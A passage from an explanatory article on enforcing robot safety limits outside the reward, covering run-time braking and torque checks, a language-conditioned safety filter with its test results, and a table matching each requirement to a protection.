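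They tested each version over 900 simulated episodes in which the robots reached for as many target points as possible:

| Robot and type of violation | Episodes with violations, without the check | Episodes with violations, with the check | Targets reached, without | Targets reached, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed humanoid: collisions | 64.8% | 0% | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| One industrial arm: torque | 52.3% | 0% | 8.9 | 8.2 |
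| Two industrial arms: torque | 84.3% | 0% | 8.4 | 6.2 |

In these tests, the researchers added the check after training. When they also used it during training, the humanoid reached up to 17.6 targets, and the check overrode 7.0% of decisions instead of 23.0%. An engineer should therefore include run-time limits in the simulation before training begins.

The check depends on accurate information about the robot and its surroundings. Kiemel and Kröger assume that the position and shape of every obstacle are known, and the method doesn't guarantee safety around obstacles that move freely, such as people. Errors in the robot's simulated mass would also affect the predicted torques. The robot must also be able to stop safely, which may not be possible in mid-stride.

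#### Filters that follow written instructions

A braking check treats every modelled obstacle as something to avoid, but whether the robot may touch an object often depends on the task. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a safety filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box". At each time step, a neural network estimates whether the proposed action could lead to a violation. If so, the filter looks for the closest alternative that it rates as safe.

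They tested the filter in 50 simulated scenes per task, once with the exact positions of objects and once with camera images. The grabbing task requires the robot to move a block to a goal area, and success in the wiping task is the share of dirt removed:

| Task | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | none | 76% | 100% |
| Grabbing | exact positions | 46% | 60% |
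| Grabbing | cameras | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping | none | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping | exact positions | 48% | 9% |
| Wiping | cameras | 72% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions, but the rates were still far too high for it to be the only protection. Task success also fell sharply. Poor perception explains part of the problem, especially in wiping, but collisions occurred in nearly half the episodes even with exact positions, so the learned filter is also a source of error.

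The filter follows the instruction to some extent. In a separate grabbing test, the robot touched permitted objects in 74% of attempts and prohibited ones in 26%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the figures were 60% and 52%, so it barely distinguished permitted objects from prohibited ones. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey an instruction.

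They also asked eleven models that interpret images and text whether a robot had disturbed a named object. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe scenes. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but raised false alarms in 64.4% of the safe scenes. The researchers therefore trained their filter with exact distances from the simulator instead of a model's judgements.

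### Choosing where to enforce each requirement

A requirement belongs outside the reward when it has a clear numerical limit and a single violation can do damage. The engineer should set that limit somewhat below the point of damage, because a policy may operate right up to it. Kiemel and Kröger's fast arm reached 1.00 of its limit on both position and speed. A penalty is still useful for wear, which has no sharp threshold, and for teaching the robot to avoid situations where the controller has to intervene.

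| Requirement | Main protection | Perception needed | Role left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position and speed | safe range of accelerations | none beyond joint sensors | learn to work within the range |
| Peak torque | clamp | none | learn the task with the clamp active |
| Motor heating | controller limit on average torque | none beyond motor sensors | penalty, to avoid frequent interruptions |
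| Smoothness | limit on the change between commands | none | penalty on jerky movement |
| Grip force | stop at a force threshold | force sensor | penalty or constraint, to learn a gentle grip |
| Fixed obstacles | braking check | map of the scene | learn paths that rarely trigger braking |
| Speed near people | the robot's designated safety functions | reliable detection of people | slower movement and wider margins |
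| Collateral disturbance | constraint in training, possibly with a filter | identity and position of nearby objects | most of the protection |

These methods may only move the omission from the reward to the list of constraints. An engineer who forgets hip speed when writing a reward can forget it just as easily when writing constraints. The robot that swung its legs at 8.9 radians per second is an example of what happens when that limit is missing.

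The objection is weaker for hardware limits because they depend on the robot, not the task. Suppose a team wants a hundred skills for one robot with four hardware limits. If every generated reward needs its own penalties, the language model has 400 chances to omit one or weight it wrongly. If the controller enforces the limits instead, the team writes only four. A missing limit would then affect all hundred skills, but four entries are easy to check against a data sheet. Kiemel and Kröger's software can read joint limits and the shapes of robot parts from standard robot description files, which means much of this work carries over to other robots. The team would still need to review the limits after fitting a heavier tool.

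The objection largely holds for collateral disturbance. A robot has to avoid the glass in front of a cup when fetching the cup, but has to pick up that glass when clearing the table. No data sheet lists which objects are fragile, valuable or in use. Tabbara and colleagues similarly point out that safety requirements can differ between users and environments even for the same task. Their filter lets a user state such a requirement without retraining, but someone still has to notice the glass and specify that the robot should avoid it.
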